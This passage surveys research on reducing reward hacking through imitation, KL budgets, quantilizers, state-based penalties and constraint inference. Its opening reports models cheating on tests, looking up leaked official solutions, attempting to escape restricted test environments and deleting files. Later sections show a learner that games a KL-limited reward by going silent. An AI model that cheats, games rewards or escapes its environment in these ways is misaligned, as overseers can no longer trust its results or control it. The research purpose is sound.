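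Thaman's comparison of two DeepSeek models is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. R1-Zero, which learned from checked answers, cheated in 13.9% of cases, while DeepSeek-V3, which relied more on copying examples, cheated in 0.6%. The two started from the same base model, but all of their later training differed. Gui also attributes the search for official solutions to training environments that had leaked those solutions. This explanation is plausible, but Gui did not test it by training a model.

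The cause of the incidents during security tests is still uncertain, and Anthropic found no single origin for the models' biased reasoning. Milder versions appeared during reinforcement learning but did not become more common as it continued, which suggests the training was not consistently rewarding them. Another test measured attempts to break out of a restricted environment, and Anthropic suspects that reward hacking explains most of the difference between its models on that test. There is even less evidence about what causes ordinary side effects such as deleted files. The studies that count them compare agents, models and instructions, but not the same model before and after outcome training.

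Anthropic's investigation did find that one kind of training task helped. These tasks were impossible to complete legitimately, and the model earned its reward only by accepting this and stopping. Anthropic had left them out of the final training of Mythos 5, partly because it worried that they made the model lazy. When it later continued training an earlier copy of the model with more of these tasks, the average score for biased reasoning fell from about 5.2 to 2.8, on a scale where 1 is best and 10 is worst. The released model scored about 4.1.

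## Keeping the learner close to what the demonstrator would do

Training a model on tasks that reward it for stopping protects against the kinds of misconduct the task designers thought of. Training it to copy people offers broader protection, because an accurate copy does nothing that those people would not do.

### The safety case for imitation

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, apply this argument to human extinction. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept extinction if they did. An AI that took control and let humanity die out would therefore be a terrible imitation of a person. Training pushes the learner to be indistinguishable from people, so anyone who predicts such a disaster needs to explain carefully how training would fail. Cohen and Hutter examine six explanations and reject them all. In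 most of them, some part of the learner acquires its own goals and takes over its behaviour.

The AI researcher David Krueger gave one of the six in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019). People's decisions come partly from planning, so a flexible model that learns to predict them will probably learn to plan, though not exactly as people do. A person may plan only so far ahead, or want only a limited amount of something. Planning without those limits is simpler to describe, so the model may learn that instead, which could give it reasons to seek power that the person never had.

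Cohen and Hutter reply that the two kinds of planning are easy to tell apart. Someone who spends hours on the wording of a paper is trying hard, but does not first take over the world to make sure the paper succeeds. A model that predicted that people would plan without limits would make bad predictions, and training would correct it. People might happen to act optimally in a few situations, but a model that planned without limits only in those situations would need one account of people for most of its data and another for the exceptions. Training should not favour such a complicated explanation.

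Krueger called an earlier version of this reply a very good argument, but wasn't sure how decisive it was, because a neural network might discover planning before it learns people's limits and could be dangerous in between. He also allowed that small mistakes in imitation might be harmless. The reply is convincing for a network that has finished training on plenty of data. It is weaker for situations unlike any in the data, because the right planner and the wrong one may have made the same predictions during training.

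The safety case also depends on what people are unable to do. Nobody has taken over the world, but nobody has had a realistic chance to, so we have little evidence of how people would use much greater abilities. This lack of evidence doesn't matter while the learner only copies people, because an accurate copy shares their limitations. As Cohen and Hutter point out, someone writing a story about an AI that conquers the world could not supply a plan that would work, and neither could an accurate imitator of that writer. If designers also reward the learner for results, it may find plans that no person could.

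### Meeting halfway

A learner with different abilities can't copy the demonstrator accurately, and its closest attempt may be useless, as with the robot that fails at stacking because it can't stack fast. In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Christiano proposes that the demonstrator also adapt by doing the task in a way the learner can match. He describes a game with three players.

| Player | What the player tries to do |
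|---|---|
| Hugh, a person | Always completes the task, and otherwise tries to pass for Arthur |
| Arthur, the AI in training | Tries to pass for Hugh |
| Eva, another AI | Tries to tell which of the two produced an output |

If Hugh stacks blocks in three seconds, Eva can distinguish him from Arthur, the robot, by his speed. Hugh therefore slows down until she can't. He always completes the stack, so Eva can still identify Arthur if the blocks collapse, and Arthur does best by stacking slowly and successfully. Arthur learns what the user wanted without anyone defining a reward for a good stack.

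The game doesn't reward any player for what happens in the world. Only Hugh thinks about how to get the task done, which makes a carefully engineered catastrophe much less likely. Eva adds some protection. Hugh is very unlikely to do anything catastrophic, so if Eva can recognise a catastrophic action, she will attribute it to Arthur, which gives Arthur a reason to avoid it.

Hugh can adapt only if he can find out how Eva tells his actions from Arthur's. He could learn this by trial and error, or Eva could explain her judgements. Playing the game for every decision would take too much work, so Christiano suggests letting Arthur act alone most of the time. Occasionally the system would pause before carrying out Arthur's action, and Hugh would produce his own action for Eva to compare with it. Christiano notes on Arbital that researchers already meet their systems halfway, without calling it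 that, by choosing tasks and methods that the systems can imitate.

The method fails when Hugh and Arthur share no way of doing the task. Suppose Hugh can move only by walking and Arthur only by crawling. Both can cross a room, but Eva can always tell them apart, so Arthur can't learn to cross it by playing the game. Christiano calls what Arthur can learn the "intersection" of the two players' abilities, which may be much weaker than either player. More precisely, training fails if Eva can sort the ways of doing the task into two groups, one with no way Hugh can learn and the other with no way Arthur can learn. Christiano thinks we can't hope for a better result from imitation, because in such a case Arthur can't do the task in a human-like way at all.

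### A budget for departing from the demonstrator

To get the crawling robot across the room, its designers have to reward it for arriving. They can still discourage it from straying far from what a person would do. The usual method, standard in training language models from human feedback, subtracts a KL divergence from the reward:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t r_t \;-\; \lambda \sum_t D\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,b(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)\right].$$

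Here $b$ is the *base policy*, usually a model trained to imitate people, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. Designers can also set a fixed limit on the total divergence.

If the base policy takes an action with probability $\varepsilon$, a learner that always takes it has a KL divergence of $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ nats from the base policy. The divergence is about 10 nats for an action that the base policy takes once in 22,000 times, and infinite for one that it never takes. Limiting total variation instead would be much worse, because a learner with a limit of 0.1 could, in 10% of cases, take an action that no person ever takes.

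In practice the base policy only approximates the people it imitates. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that a learner can therefore stay close to the base policy while doing things those people would never do. Suppose a person would never send a certain email, but the imitator can't be sure and gives it a probability of 1%. The imitator is still a good copy, with a forward divergence of only 0.01 nats. A learner that sends the email every time diverges from the imitator by $\ln 100$, or 4.6 nats, but its divergence from the person is infinite.

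They prove that the problem persists even for an ideal imitator. This imitator considers every computer program that might describe the demonstrator, and gives more weight to programs that are short and fit the record well. The proof runs as follows:

1. For each program that describes the demonstrator, there is another that agrees with it until some unprecedented event, then switches to earning a nearly maximal reward.
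2. The record can't distinguish the two programs, because the event has not happened yet.
3. If the switch adds $\Delta$ bits to the program, the second program has at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the first.
4. When the event occurs, the imitator must therefore give at least that much probability to the switch, and a learner can follow the switched program for a total cost of at most $\Delta$ bits, or $0.69\,\Delta$ nats.

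$\Delta$ is small when the event and the reward are easy to describe, and "add up the reward signal" is very easy to describe. If $\Delta$ were 100 bits, a budget of 69 nats would be enough for the rest of the learner's existence. Spread over a million actions, that is less than 0.0001 nats per action, which would look very strict.

More demonstrations hardly help. As they accumulate, the simplest event that is still unprecedented becomes more complex, but its complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Cohen and colleagues compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions however much data their developers collect.

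The theorem concerns an imitator that nobody could build. It proves that some harmful policy would incur little penalty for departing from that imitator, but not that training would find it. The researchers therefore tested the idea on a real language model, Mixtral. Their agent played a teacher in a written conversation. The original model played the student and also served as the base policy. A separate program rewarded the agent according to how positive the student's replies sounded. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5.

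With a total budget of 20 nats per conversation, the agent learned to say nothing. It used most of the budget on its first few empty turns. After that, the base model gave more silence a high probability, so staying silent used almost none of the budget. With 10 nats, the agent used nearly all its budget in the same way and had moderate success. The researchers doubt that a teacher would repeatedly answer remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" with silence in even one in 22,000 real conversations. If they are right, the agent stayed within 10 nats of the model but moved more than 10 nats away from real people.

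Another language model compared the transcripts and preferred the untrained base model to the 10-nat agent in 84.7% of pairs, and to the 20-nat agent in 88.7%. When the researchers lengthened the conversations without raising the budget, empty turns became more frequent with a 20-nat budget and stayed about as frequent with a 10-nat budget. Designers should therefore limit the total divergence rather than the average per token. The evidence comes from six agents on one artificial task, where silence did little harm. The experiment also does not test one step of the theory, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward.

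They propose a more pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability it has under any plausible account of the demonstrator. Suppose the demonstrator turns left 90% of the time under one account and 60% under another, and otherwise turns right. The imitator turns left 60% of the time, turns right 10% of the time, and asks for help the remaining 30%. If the true account is among the plausible ones, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does, so a learner that stays close to the imitator is guaranteed to stay at least as close to the demonstrator.

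*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) proposes an imitator that can ask for help. Its theorems imply that events which are extremely unlikely when the demonstrator acts remain unlikely when the imitator acts. The probability that the imitator asks for help falls towards zero over time. But nobody knows how to compute such an imitator for a large model, and Cohen and colleagues accept that staying this close to people could limit how far an AI surpasses them.

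### Choosing at random among the better actions

A KL budget limits the average departure from the demonstrator, so a learner can use all of it on one rare and harmful action. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an alternative called a *quantilizer*, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. The learner ranks the actions a person might take by how well they serve the stated goal. It keeps the top fraction $q$, weighted by how often the person would take each one, and picks from these at random.

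If the person takes action $a$ with probability $b(a)$, the quantilizer takes it with probability $Q(a) \le b(a)/q$. For any harm $c(a)$ that is never negative,

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a b(a)\,c(a).$$

Sampling from the top 10% of a person's actions therefore raises the expected harm at most tenfold, and sampling from the top 1% raises it at most a hundredfold. This holds even for harms nobody has thought of. Taylor also proved that no other strategy does better at the goal under the same limit on harm.

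For example, suppose an AI has to make money on the stock market, and the most profitable action also causes a crash. Human traders would take that action once in 10,000 decisions.

| Learner | How often it causes a crash |
|---|---|
| Accurate copy | 0.01% |
| Quantilizer, top 10% | 0.1% |
| Quantilizer, top 1% | 1% |
| Any learner with a KL budget of 2.3 nats | up to 32% |
| Maximiser | 100% |

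The quantilizer that samples from the top 10% also has a divergence of 2.3 nats, but it spreads this over many actions.

The bound allows up to ten times the demonstrator's expected harm, so it offers little protection when that harm is already large. It also weakens quickly when the learner makes many decisions, because the factors multiply. After ten separate choices from the top 10%, a particular sequence of actions can be $10^{10}$ times as likely as it was for the demonstrator. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers do badly in such repeated situations.

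Carey (2019), in *How Useful is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, found that the guarantee also requires a limit on how much better an action can be than its measured score. Suppose people sometimes do great good that nobody measures, and this makes up for harm that nobody measures either. A quantilizer may discard the actions that do good and choose the harmful ones more often. If neither the unmeasured good nor the unmeasured harm is limited, only exact copying has any guarantee. If only the harm is limited, plain maximising has a guarantee too, and the better of these two guarantees is stronger than the quantilizer's.

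Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated games with flawed rewards. In one, a hopping robot was rewarded for how far it leaned forward, and an agent that maximised this reward fell over. Quantilizers did better than maximisers in all three games, but they clearly beat plain imitation only with the hopping robot, when the learner copied just the top 1% of attempts. In the other two games they did somewhat worse than imitation, even though one of these was the only game to which the theoretical guarantee applied. The guarantee didn't strictly cover Carey's quantilizers, because they learned from a limited number of recorded games and copied them imperfectly.

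### Penalising where the learner ends up

A penalty on unfamiliar actions works poorly when the learner's body differs from the demonstrator's. A robot with suction cups could lift a plate straight off a table without harming anyone. But no person lifts a plate that way, so the KL penalty is infinite and a quantilizer would never select the action.

The same penalty can also be too weak, because small changes in action may add up. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives an example from a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes. The designers want healthy patients, but their reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A learner that gives slightly less insulin each time stays close to the base policy's actions, but the patient's blood sugar moves far outside the healthy range.

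They propose comparing the situations that the two policies reach. A policy's *occupancy measure* is the share of time it spends in each state, taking each action, with later times counting for less:

$$\mu_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t\, P(s_t = s \text{ and } a_t = a \mid \pi).$$

The learner then maximises the flawed reward $\tilde r$ minus a penalty for spending its time differently from the base policy:

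$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[\tilde r] - \lambda\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_b)}, \qquad \chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_b) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\left[\frac{\mu_\pi}{\mu_b} - 1\right].$$

The *chi-squared divergence* $\chi^2$ penalizes visits to places the base policy hardly ever visits much more heavily than KL does. If the learner spends 10% of its time in a place where the base policy spends 0.01%, the KL divergence is 0.6, but $\chi^2$ is about 100.

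This penalty comes with a guarantee. Let $r$ be the correlation between the flawed reward and the true one in the situations the base policy meets. Measured in standard deviations, the learner's improvement over the base policy on the true reward is at least

$$\frac{1}{r}\left(\text{improvement on the flawed reward} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

With $r = 0.8$, $\chi^2 = 4$ and an improvement of 1.5 on the flawed reward, the true reward must rise by at least 0.375. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that penalties on actions allow no such guarantee in general.

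They compared the penalties in several simulations. The scores below measure the true reward, which the learners never saw, and higher is better. Traffic and insulin scores are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic rules | Insulin | Watering tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Flawed reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
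| $\chi^2$ penalty on states | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | 9.07 |
| $\chi^2$ penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

Every penalty prevented the worst results. In the insulin test, the penalty on actions left patients no better off than the base policy did. The penalty on states and actions closed about 86% of the gap between the base policy and a learner trained on the true reward. In the pandemic test, every method produced only small gains.

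The row for states alone matters most for a learner with a different body, because a penalty that includes actions still forbids using the suction cups. The penalty on states alone beat the penalty on actions in three of the four tests but did worse in traffic. The researchers reported each method with its best penalty weight, which designers could not identify without knowing the true reward. The learner had the same abilities as the base policy in every test, so the results show that comparing states is a better safeguard against flawed rewards, but not how well it works across different bodies.

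If the robot's body differs from the demonstrator's, designers would have to leave the robot's posture out of the states they compare, or its suction cups would again count as a departure. A penalty on unfamiliar states also discourages new results. If people only stack three blocks, the penalty would apply to a stack of four, however much the user would like it.

For chatbots that give a single reply, the two kinds of penalty are equivalent. Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ for language models that use tools or hold long conversations, where a series of ordinary-looking actions can lead to an unusual situation.

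### Limits that people's behaviour reveals

All of these methods discourage anything unusual, whether or not it would bother anyone. A learner could be more selective if it could infer what people had deliberately avoided.

Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, observe that people have already arranged the places where robots will work. Alice asks a robot to go to a door and forgets to mention a vase on the way. The vase is intact although she has lived around it for some time, which suggests that she has been avoiding it. The robot looks for the preferences $\theta$ that make the present state $s_0$ most likely, by adding up all the past behaviour $\tau$ that could have led to it:

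$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\tau \text{ ending in } s_0} p(\tau \mid \theta).$$

If a careless Alice would have had a 60% chance of breaking the vase by now, and a careful Alice a 1% chance, then an intact vase is about 2.5 times as likely if she is careful.

The method also lets a robot infer which side effects people want, which general side-effect penalties can't do. In one test, a toy train was running and one of Alice's two batteries was gone. The robot inferred that she wanted the train to keep running, so it put in the other battery before the train stopped. In another, it found apples in a basket, inferred that she wanted apples picked, and picked more without instructions.

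These were tiny simulated worlds, and the robot knew exactly how each one worked. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced that knowledge with learned models. The method reproduced a specific skill in a simulated robot from a single state taken while an expert was performing it.

Demonstrations can reveal limits more directly when the learner already knows the goal. In Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the learner starts with a known reward and predicts which routes people would take if nothing were forbidden. If people consistently avoid a good route, something probably rules it out. Let $P(C)$ be the predicted probability that a route would break a proposed rule $C$. If none of $N$ demonstrations breaks the rule, adding it makes them more likely by a factor of

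$$\left(\frac{1}{1-P(C)}\right)^{N}.$$

Suppose the learner expects 80% of people to cut across a lawn, but all ten people it observes walk round it. A rule against walking on the lawn would make this behaviour $5^{10}$, or nearly 10 million, times as likely. The algorithm adds whichever rule most increases the likelihood of the observed behaviour, then repeats the process. If even one person crosses the lawn, the algorithm excludes the rule, so it can't learn rules that people usually but not always follow. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) counts this general approach among the most studied, and describes a version with a penalty for adding too many rules.

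The inference fails when people avoided something because they couldn't do it. Scobee and Sastry give the example of a general car model that allows speeds of up to 500 km/h and accelerations of up to 12 m/s². The demonstrator's car never exceeds 100 km/h, because of a speed limit, or 4 m/s², because of its engine. The method would infer both as constraints. A learner with a better engine should obey the speed limit but has no reason to obey the acceleration limit, and the demonstrations don't show which limit is a rule and which comes from the engine.

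Telling the learner about the engine removes the false rule. If the demonstrator could never have accelerated faster than 4 m/s², then $P(C)$ is zero and the factor is 1, so the demonstrations are not evidence for or against a limit on acceleration. Hard acceleration might still be dangerous on that road, but the learner can't tell that from the demonstrations.

Shah and colleagues demonstrate the resulting failure with a vase that is far from Alice's route but on the robot's. Alice would have left the vase intact whether or not she cared about it, so the robot learns almost nothing about her preference from seeing it intact, and breaks it on the way to the door. Relative reachability, a general penalty for destroying opportunities, protects the vase but also stops the robot from using the battery, so the train runs out of power.
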